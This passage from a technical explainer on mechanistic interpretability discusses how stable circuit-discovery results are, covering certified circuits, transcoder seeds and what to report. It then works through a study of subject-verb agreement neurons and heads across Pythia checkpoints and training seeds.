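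Mahale argues against the reply using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts than their accuracy alone would produce. Kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The least accurate circuits were right 51% of the time, so they weren't performing the task. The most accurate were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. For these, a low kappa mainly shows that their few mistakes fell on different prompts, which could happen with two imperfect copies of one mechanism.

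A transfer test is more convincing than any of these summary numbers. It runs each circuit on the prompts used to find the others and measures how much performance falls. The test should keep only the selected edges. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in experiments by Makou and colleagues.

### Certified circuits

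*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the unstable parts of a circuit instead of measuring instability afterwards. Its procedure works with any method that turns a dataset into a circuit. Each run randomly deletes prompts, each with the same fixed probability, and finds a circuit on those that remain. A component is certified as in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and as out if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$. The procedure abstains on all other components.

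The guarantee concerns a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. If the deletion probability is $p$, the number of edits it covers is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor .$$

Suppose someone replaces $r$ prompts. A run deletes all $r$ of them with probability $p^r$, in which case the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share started above $\tau$, it stays above one half, and the component keeps a majority of the votes, as long as $p^r\ge 1.5-\tau$, which gives the formula. A component that started only just above $\tau$ could still move into the abstain category.

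With $\tau=0.9$ and a deletion probability of $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers four edits, and each run uses about a tenth of the prompts. With $p=0.5$, it covers none. To cover replacing an entire dataset, $p$ would have to be so high that runs would keep less than one prompt on average. Certification is therefore useful against a few odd examples, but it doesn't guarantee that a fresh sample will give the same circuit. It also doesn't cover changes in the estimator or the ablation.

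Stability is easier to achieve when the method can abstain on components with inconsistent evidence, but this can leave important components out of the circuit. Suppose two redundant edges perform the same function, and each run happens to select one of them. Each edge appears in about half of the runs, so the method abstains on both and the certified circuit contains neither. In practice the loss can be small. Anani and colleagues report certified GPT-2 circuits with up to 80% fewer edges than the uncertified ones at the same or higher accuracy. But accuracy alone may not reveal missing backup components, so a completeness test is worth adding.

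A simpler version of the same idea runs the search several times and keeps the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the copying experiments, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Dictionary seeds

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, so the features they learn can depend on the random seed. Two transcoders trained with different seeds can reconstruct an MLP's output equally well using different features. For example, one might learn a single feature for Texas, while the other learns separate features for its cities and its politics. The attribution graphs for a prompt about Dallas would then have different nodes, even with the same language model and prompt.

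Makou and colleagues say it is an open question whether circuits made of dictionary features vary as much as circuits made of heads and MLPs. Results on edges can't answer this question, because the features themselves change with the dictionary seed.

Feature 512 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 512 in another, so the Jaccard similarity of two graphs is meaningless if it is computed from feature index numbers. A researcher first has to match features, for example by requiring both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors to have a cosine similarity above 0.7. If two graphs have ten features each and six of them match, the Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The result depends on the threshold, and the single Texas feature might match neither of the two narrower ones, although those two together do similar work.

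It therefore also helps to compare something that doesn't depend on the features, such as each input token's influence on the answer. One can also suppress the group of features thought to represent Texas in each graph and see whether the original model's answer changes in the same way. If the token influences and intervention effects match but the features differ, the two graphs may just divide the same computation differently. If the intervention effects differ too, neither graph should be trusted yet.

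Comparing seeds requires at least two transcoders trained on the same data with the same settings. Training two is practical for a small model, but someone who downloads a published transcoder for a large model may have no second seed to compare with. A transcoder of another size is a rough substitute, although any difference could then come from the size. Features that closely copy a neuron are probably the safest to rely on, because the model's weights give an independent reason to expect them.

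### What to report

The basic check is to repeat the attribution on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard similarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* suggests 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. No theory supports that number, and a circuit below it can still be useful if the instability is known.

Bootstrapping takes little compute for a method that averages scores over prompts. If the researcher saves the scores for each prompt, each bootstrap sample only requires averaging them again, without rerunning the model. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, this means storing about 32 million scores. Reporting how often each edge appears is also useful, because a single average can hide that 50 edges appear in every sample and another 50 appear only in some.

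The average over pairs of circuits should be reported with an interval that accounts for the dependence between pairs. Four circuits give six pairs, so one unusual circuit affects three of them. Mahale deals with this by resampling circuits instead of pairs. Faithfulness also needs care, because its denominator is close to zero on prompts where the full model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 in a larger circuit. Averaging the metric over prompts before dividing avoids most of this problem.

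The settings to state are the estimator and its number of steps, the prompt on which it takes the gradient, the rule for combining scores, the ablation, the metric, the cutoff and the prompt templates. For transcoders, they also include the version and seed. If there is only time to vary a few, the results above suggest starting with the templates, the rule for combining scores and the metric. Repeating everything at several circuit sizes takes little extra compute, since the ranking doesn't change.

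The overlap between circuits needs a random baseline with the same number of edges. A short report, with invented numbers, could read: "Over 100 bootstrap samples of 1,000 prompts, 200-edge circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.72 (95% interval 0.68–0.76), compared with 0.003 for random circuits. Using the median instead of the mean lowered the similarity to 0.41. On a second template, the circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.60." With figures like these, a reader could judge how far to trust the circuit.

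## A worked study: subject-verb agreement across training seeds

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues published a study of how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. They used gradient scores to rank neurons, tested the top neurons by intervention, and repeated the search at several points in training and in models trained from different random seeds. Their procedure is a useful example because it includes checks on the gradient approximation. They also measured variation across training seeds, which the previous section set aside.

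### Models and prompts

The Pythia models come with checkpoints saved throughout training. Yao and colleagues studied one Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, while Pythia-410M has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 MLP neurons. Nine of the Pythia-410M runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). A new seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already tracked agreement in Pythia models, but with heads and whole MLP layers as components.

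A typical prompt is "The guard near the doctors", with "The guards near the doctors" as its counterfactual. Yao and colleagues computed the scores from 400 such pairs and ran the tests on 192 others. Both sets use the same 16 subject nouns, so the test pairs are new combinations of familiar words. The agreement gap is the average log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Pythia-1B has a gap of +3.48 at the end of training.

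The scores are zero-baseline RelP scores for direct effects, with normalisation, GELU gates and attention weights frozen. For Pythia-1B, scoring every neuron at one token position took about 40 seconds on a single A40 GPU.

### Necessity, sufficiency and k50

Write $G$ for the agreement gap on the clean prompts and $G'$ for the gap on the counterfactual prompts, still measured in favour of the clean prompt's verb. $G'$ is therefore negative in a model that does the task. For a set of components $C$,

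$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G},\qquad
\mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow\text{cf}}}{G-G'}.$$

Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the activations in $C$ are replaced with their averages. If ablating everything would bring the gap to zero, necessity is 1 minus completeness. Sufficiency measures how far the model moves towards the other verb when the activations in $C$ are replaced with their counterfactual values. Unlike faithfulness, sufficiency is measured with the rest of the network running normally, so a set can be highly sufficient and still depend on many components outside it.

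For Pythia-1B's final circuit, averaging lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 78%. Counterfactual activations lower the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the full change from +3.48 to −3.48, so sufficiency is 83%.

The two measures are not fully independent, so passing both tests should not count as two separate pieces of evidence for a circuit. On a balanced set of prompts, a neuron's average activation is about halfway between its singular and plural values. If the network responds roughly linearly, averaging the activations changes the gap half as much as a full swap does, and the denominator of necessity is also half as large. The two percentages should then be about equal, as they are for most of the sets in the study.

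The neuron count $k_{50}$ is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject position whose necessity and sufficiency both reach 50%. Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale. For example, if 4 neurons reach 42% and 8 reach 58%, the estimate is $2^{2.5}$, or about 6.

### From scores to a tested circuit

Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, so Yao and colleagues could test every head directly, without gradients. At the final checkpoint, head 7 in layer 13 alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%.

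For the neurons, they combined top RelP candidates with a few that write in a direction associated with grammatical number, which they had found by a separate method. This gave 21 candidates, from which they removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal made the least difference. The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, the one head, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. They acknowledge that building the circuit took several judgment calls and that it isn't the complete mechanism.

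The ten subject neurons are plural detectors. One of them, in layer 5, activates at 3.31 on average for plural nouns and −0.10 for singular ones. With a zero baseline, its score on a plural prompt is about right, because zero is close to its counterfactual activation. On a singular prompt, its score is near zero because its own activation is near zero, even though switching it on would push the model towards the plural verb. Zero-baseline scores from singular prompts alone would probably have missed all ten neurons.

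The tests go beyond the prompts used for the search. Yao and colleagues replaced every neuron outside the circuit with activations from sentences of the opposite number, and the gap stayed at 3.54. They did this only within the circuit's scope, which covers the MLPs in layers 1–12 at the subject and the last two MLPs at the prediction position. Sufficiency was 82% with new subject nouns, 85% with 36 new verb pairs, and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. It fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The readout neurons may therefore work mainly when the verb directly follows a noun.

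The scope excludes the first MLP because averaging its output at the subject harms the model's predictions in general. Yao and colleagues suggest that this layer may build the representation of grammatical number that the circuit carries to the verb.

### Three checks on the approximation

Yao and colleagues compared their ranking with three alternatives.

| Alternative ranking | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
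|---|---|---|
| Activation difference instead of zero baseline | 50, in the same order | 944 |
| Total effects instead of direct effects | 42 | 356 |
| Integrated gradients with eight steps | 44 | not reported |

Only the comparison with integrated gradients tests the linearisation, because the other two rankings also take their gradients through the linearised model.

The rankings can agree at the top and disagree further down because a few neurons have large scores and many have small ones. Suppose the neuron at rank $r$ has a score of $1/r$, and switching methods changes each score by up to 0.002. The cutoff for the top 50 is 0.02, and only about ten neurons are close enough to cross it. The cutoff for the top 1,024 is about 0.001, so a change of 0.002 could push out any neuron ranked below about 335. Those neurons make up two-thirds of the list.

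The disagreement between direct and total effects is also partly systematic, since only total scores include a neuron's effects through later MLPs. Yao and colleagues consider neither choice clearly unbiased. Still, 356 shared neurons is far more than the roughly eight expected by chance for two random sets of 1,024 from a single token position in Pythia-1B.

All 18 neurons in the circuit rank in the top 35 under direct scores, total scores and integrated gradients, so the choice of method hardly affects the circuit. A claim that a particular neuron at rank 700 belongs to the agreement mechanism would not have the same support across methods.

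The claim that the circuit shrinks during training depends on neurons much lower in the ranking. In Pythia-1B, $k_{50}$ falls from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the final step, 143,000. The identity of the 555 neurons probably depends heavily on the method, but their number may not, if different neurons can contribute about equally. To test this, Yao and colleagues measured the gain from adding the top 16 neurons to the attention heads, as a share of the gain from adding the top 1,024.

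| Checkpoint | Scores | Share of necessity gain | Share of sufficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | Direct | 12% | 18% |
| Step 2,000 | Total | 11% | 16% |
| Step 143,000 | Direct | 52% | 65% |
| Step 143,000 | Total | 55% | 66% |

Both rankings show the same concentration over training, even though they share only about a third of their top 1,024 neurons. This is good evidence that the choice between direct and total effects didn't produce the concentration. The linearisation could still have produced it by being less accurate early in training, because both rankings use it and the comparison with integrated gradients covers only the final checkpoint.

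### How the ten seeds differ

All ten runs of Pythia-410M learn agreement early. Their median accuracy is 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end, and the median gap barely changes. The components behind this behaviour change much more. In the table, L22H11 means head 11 in layer 22, counting from zero, and the percentage is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Seed | $k_{50}$, step 2,000 | $k_{50}$, end | Range allowed by interpolation, end | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end |
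|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | 9–16 | L22H11 (70%) | L22H11 (65%) |
| 1 | 462 | 6 | 5–8 | L19H15 (90%) | L19H15 (81%) |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | 33–64 | L23H10 (49%) | L21H9 (34%) |
| 3 (outlier) | 491 | 30 | 17–32 | L23H11 (56%) | L23H0 (53%) |
| 4 (outlier) | 446 | 255 | 129–256 | L17H8 (94%) | L22H6 (71%) |
| 5 | 477 | 29 | 17–32 | L20H15 (80%) | L20H15 (88%) |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | 5–8 | L21H6 (42%) | L22H4 (56%) |
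| 7 | 473 | 14 | 9–16 | L17H3 (69%) | L17H3 (51%) |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | 9–16 | L22H7 (85%) | L16H13 (49%) |
| 9 | 472 | 58 | 33–64 | L23H1 (59%) | L16H14 (32%) |

The final $k_{50}$ ranges from 6 to 255, or from 6 to 58 without the two outliers. The leading head changes during training in six of the ten runs, and no run has the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

The leading head differs between seeds, which is unsurprising. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 11 to do the same job in two separately trained models. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token appear at similar times in different Pythia runs, but their positions are less consistent. The more informative differences in the table are how much of the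 signal the leading head carries, which ranges from 32% to 88% at the end of training, and whether the leading head changes within a run.

Van der Wal and colleagues had identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers because of sudden spikes in training loss and poor benchmark results. Yao and colleagues found that $k_{50}$ rises sharply at the same points, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 3 kept its ability to do agreement and its circuit shrank again, but none of the 12 neurons in its $k_{50}$ set at step 50,000 are in its final set. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and had only 20,000 steps left to relearn it. Its final count of 255 neurons may reflect a circuit that was still shrinking, especially as it shrank slowly the first time and still had 160 neurons at step 18,000.

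### Model differences and estimation error

The late reorganisation of the outliers, seeds 3 and 4, is almost certainly real. Each seed has two sets of neurons, one from step 50,000 and one from the end of training. Across the other eight seeds, 139 of the 142 neurons in the smaller sets are also in the same seed's larger set. Across seeds 3 and 4, only 1 of 47 is. The same procedure and prompts gave both results, and the training loss independently shows that something happened to these two models.

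Interpolation can't explain the widest differences in $k_{50}$ either. If adding neurons never lowers necessity or sufficiency, the true count lies between the powers of two on either side of the interpolated value. On that assumption, seeds 1 and 6 need at most 8 neurons, while seeds 2 and 9 need at least 33. Differences within a range, such as 12 against 14, are not evidence that the true counts differ. At step 2,000, eight of the ten seeds fall between 257 and 512, so there is little evidence that their counts differ. Seed 4's count may have fallen by as little as one neuron, from 257 to 256, between step 2,000 and the end.

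This error is easy to avoid. Yao and colleagues think finding the exact count takes too much computation, but repeatedly halving the range from 129 to 256 would require testing only seven more sizes, again assuming that adding neurons never lowers the result. They report that one measurement of necessity or sufficiency takes a second or two.

A poor ranking is harder to rule out. Because interventions determine whether a set reaches 50%, bad gradient scores can't make an inadequate set pass, but they can put the wrong neurons first, so that the set needs more neurons to pass. Apart from interpolation and sampling error, $k_{50}$ is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would work. A high count could mean that the model spreads the task over many neurons or that RelP ranks that model's neurons badly.

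The heads provide some independent evidence, since their scores don't use gradients. Seeds 2 and 9, which have the highest counts after seed 4, also have the weakest leading heads, at 34% and 32%. This suggests that their circuits really are more spread out. Seed 4 doesn't fit the pattern, because it has the highest count, 255, but one head carries 71% of the signal. Either many neurons feed that head, or the ranking is poor.

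The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty, which the study doesn't measure by resampling. Because $k_{50}$ is a count defined by a threshold, it can be very sensitive to small errors. An error of 3 percentage points changes $k_{50}$ by a factor of 1.4 if doubling the number of neurons adds 6 points near the threshold, but by a factor of 2.8 if doubling adds only 2 points.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied this problem for sets of attention heads in GPT-2 models. When the best set of a given size fell half a percentage point short of the required success rate, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly indicated that an adequate set existed 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time. The risk for $k_{50}$ is probably lower, because Yao and colleagues rank the neurons on separate prompts and test only one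 set of each size, instead of picking the best of many.

He and colleagues also provide good evidence that different training seeds produce different circuits. They intervened on heads in ten runs of Pythia-160M, using a fixed set of 1,000 prompt pairs for each task. On IOI, all ten runs were 91–99% accurate, but the best single head determined the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another. For subject-verb agreement, their search found sets of two to four heads that were enough to determine the answer.

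Some changes in $k_{50}$ occur because it counts neurons only at the subject, while later in training Pythia-1B relies increasingly on neurons at the preposition and at the prediction position. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the model's count rises again at the final checkpoint, and Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to this shift. A higher count at the subject therefore doesn't always mean the circuit as a whole has grown.

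### What remains untested in the ten seeds

Yao and colleagues ran the comparisons with total effects and integrated gradients on Pythia-1B. They don't name the model they used to compare zero-baseline scores with difference scores. The 18-neuron circuit and its tests on new words and sentence structures also come only from Pythia-1B.

Interventions on the ten seeds of Pythia-410M support the claim that the selected neurons and heads control agreement on the test prompts. It is unknown whether another scoring method would select the same neurons or reach 50% with fewer, or whether the selected neurons also control agreement in other sentence structures. These unknowns matter most for seed 4 and the early checkpoints, where the counts are in the hundreds and depend on the part of the ranking that was least stable in Pythia-1B.

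*RelP* reports a close match with activation patching for Pythia-410M, but that result doesn't fill this gap because it concerns whole MLP outputs on IOI prompts, with attention unfrozen.

Integrated gradients took about two minutes per checkpoint and token position in Pythia-1B, so ranking the subject neurons at six checkpoints in all ten seeds would take about two hours. If the new rankings gave similar values of $k_{50}$, the differences between seeds would be much harder to attribute to the linearisation. Patching the top 1,024 neurons one at a time would test the ranking more strictly, but it would take 17 to 34 minutes per checkpoint at a second or two per measurement. Seed 4's final checkpoint would be the best place to start.
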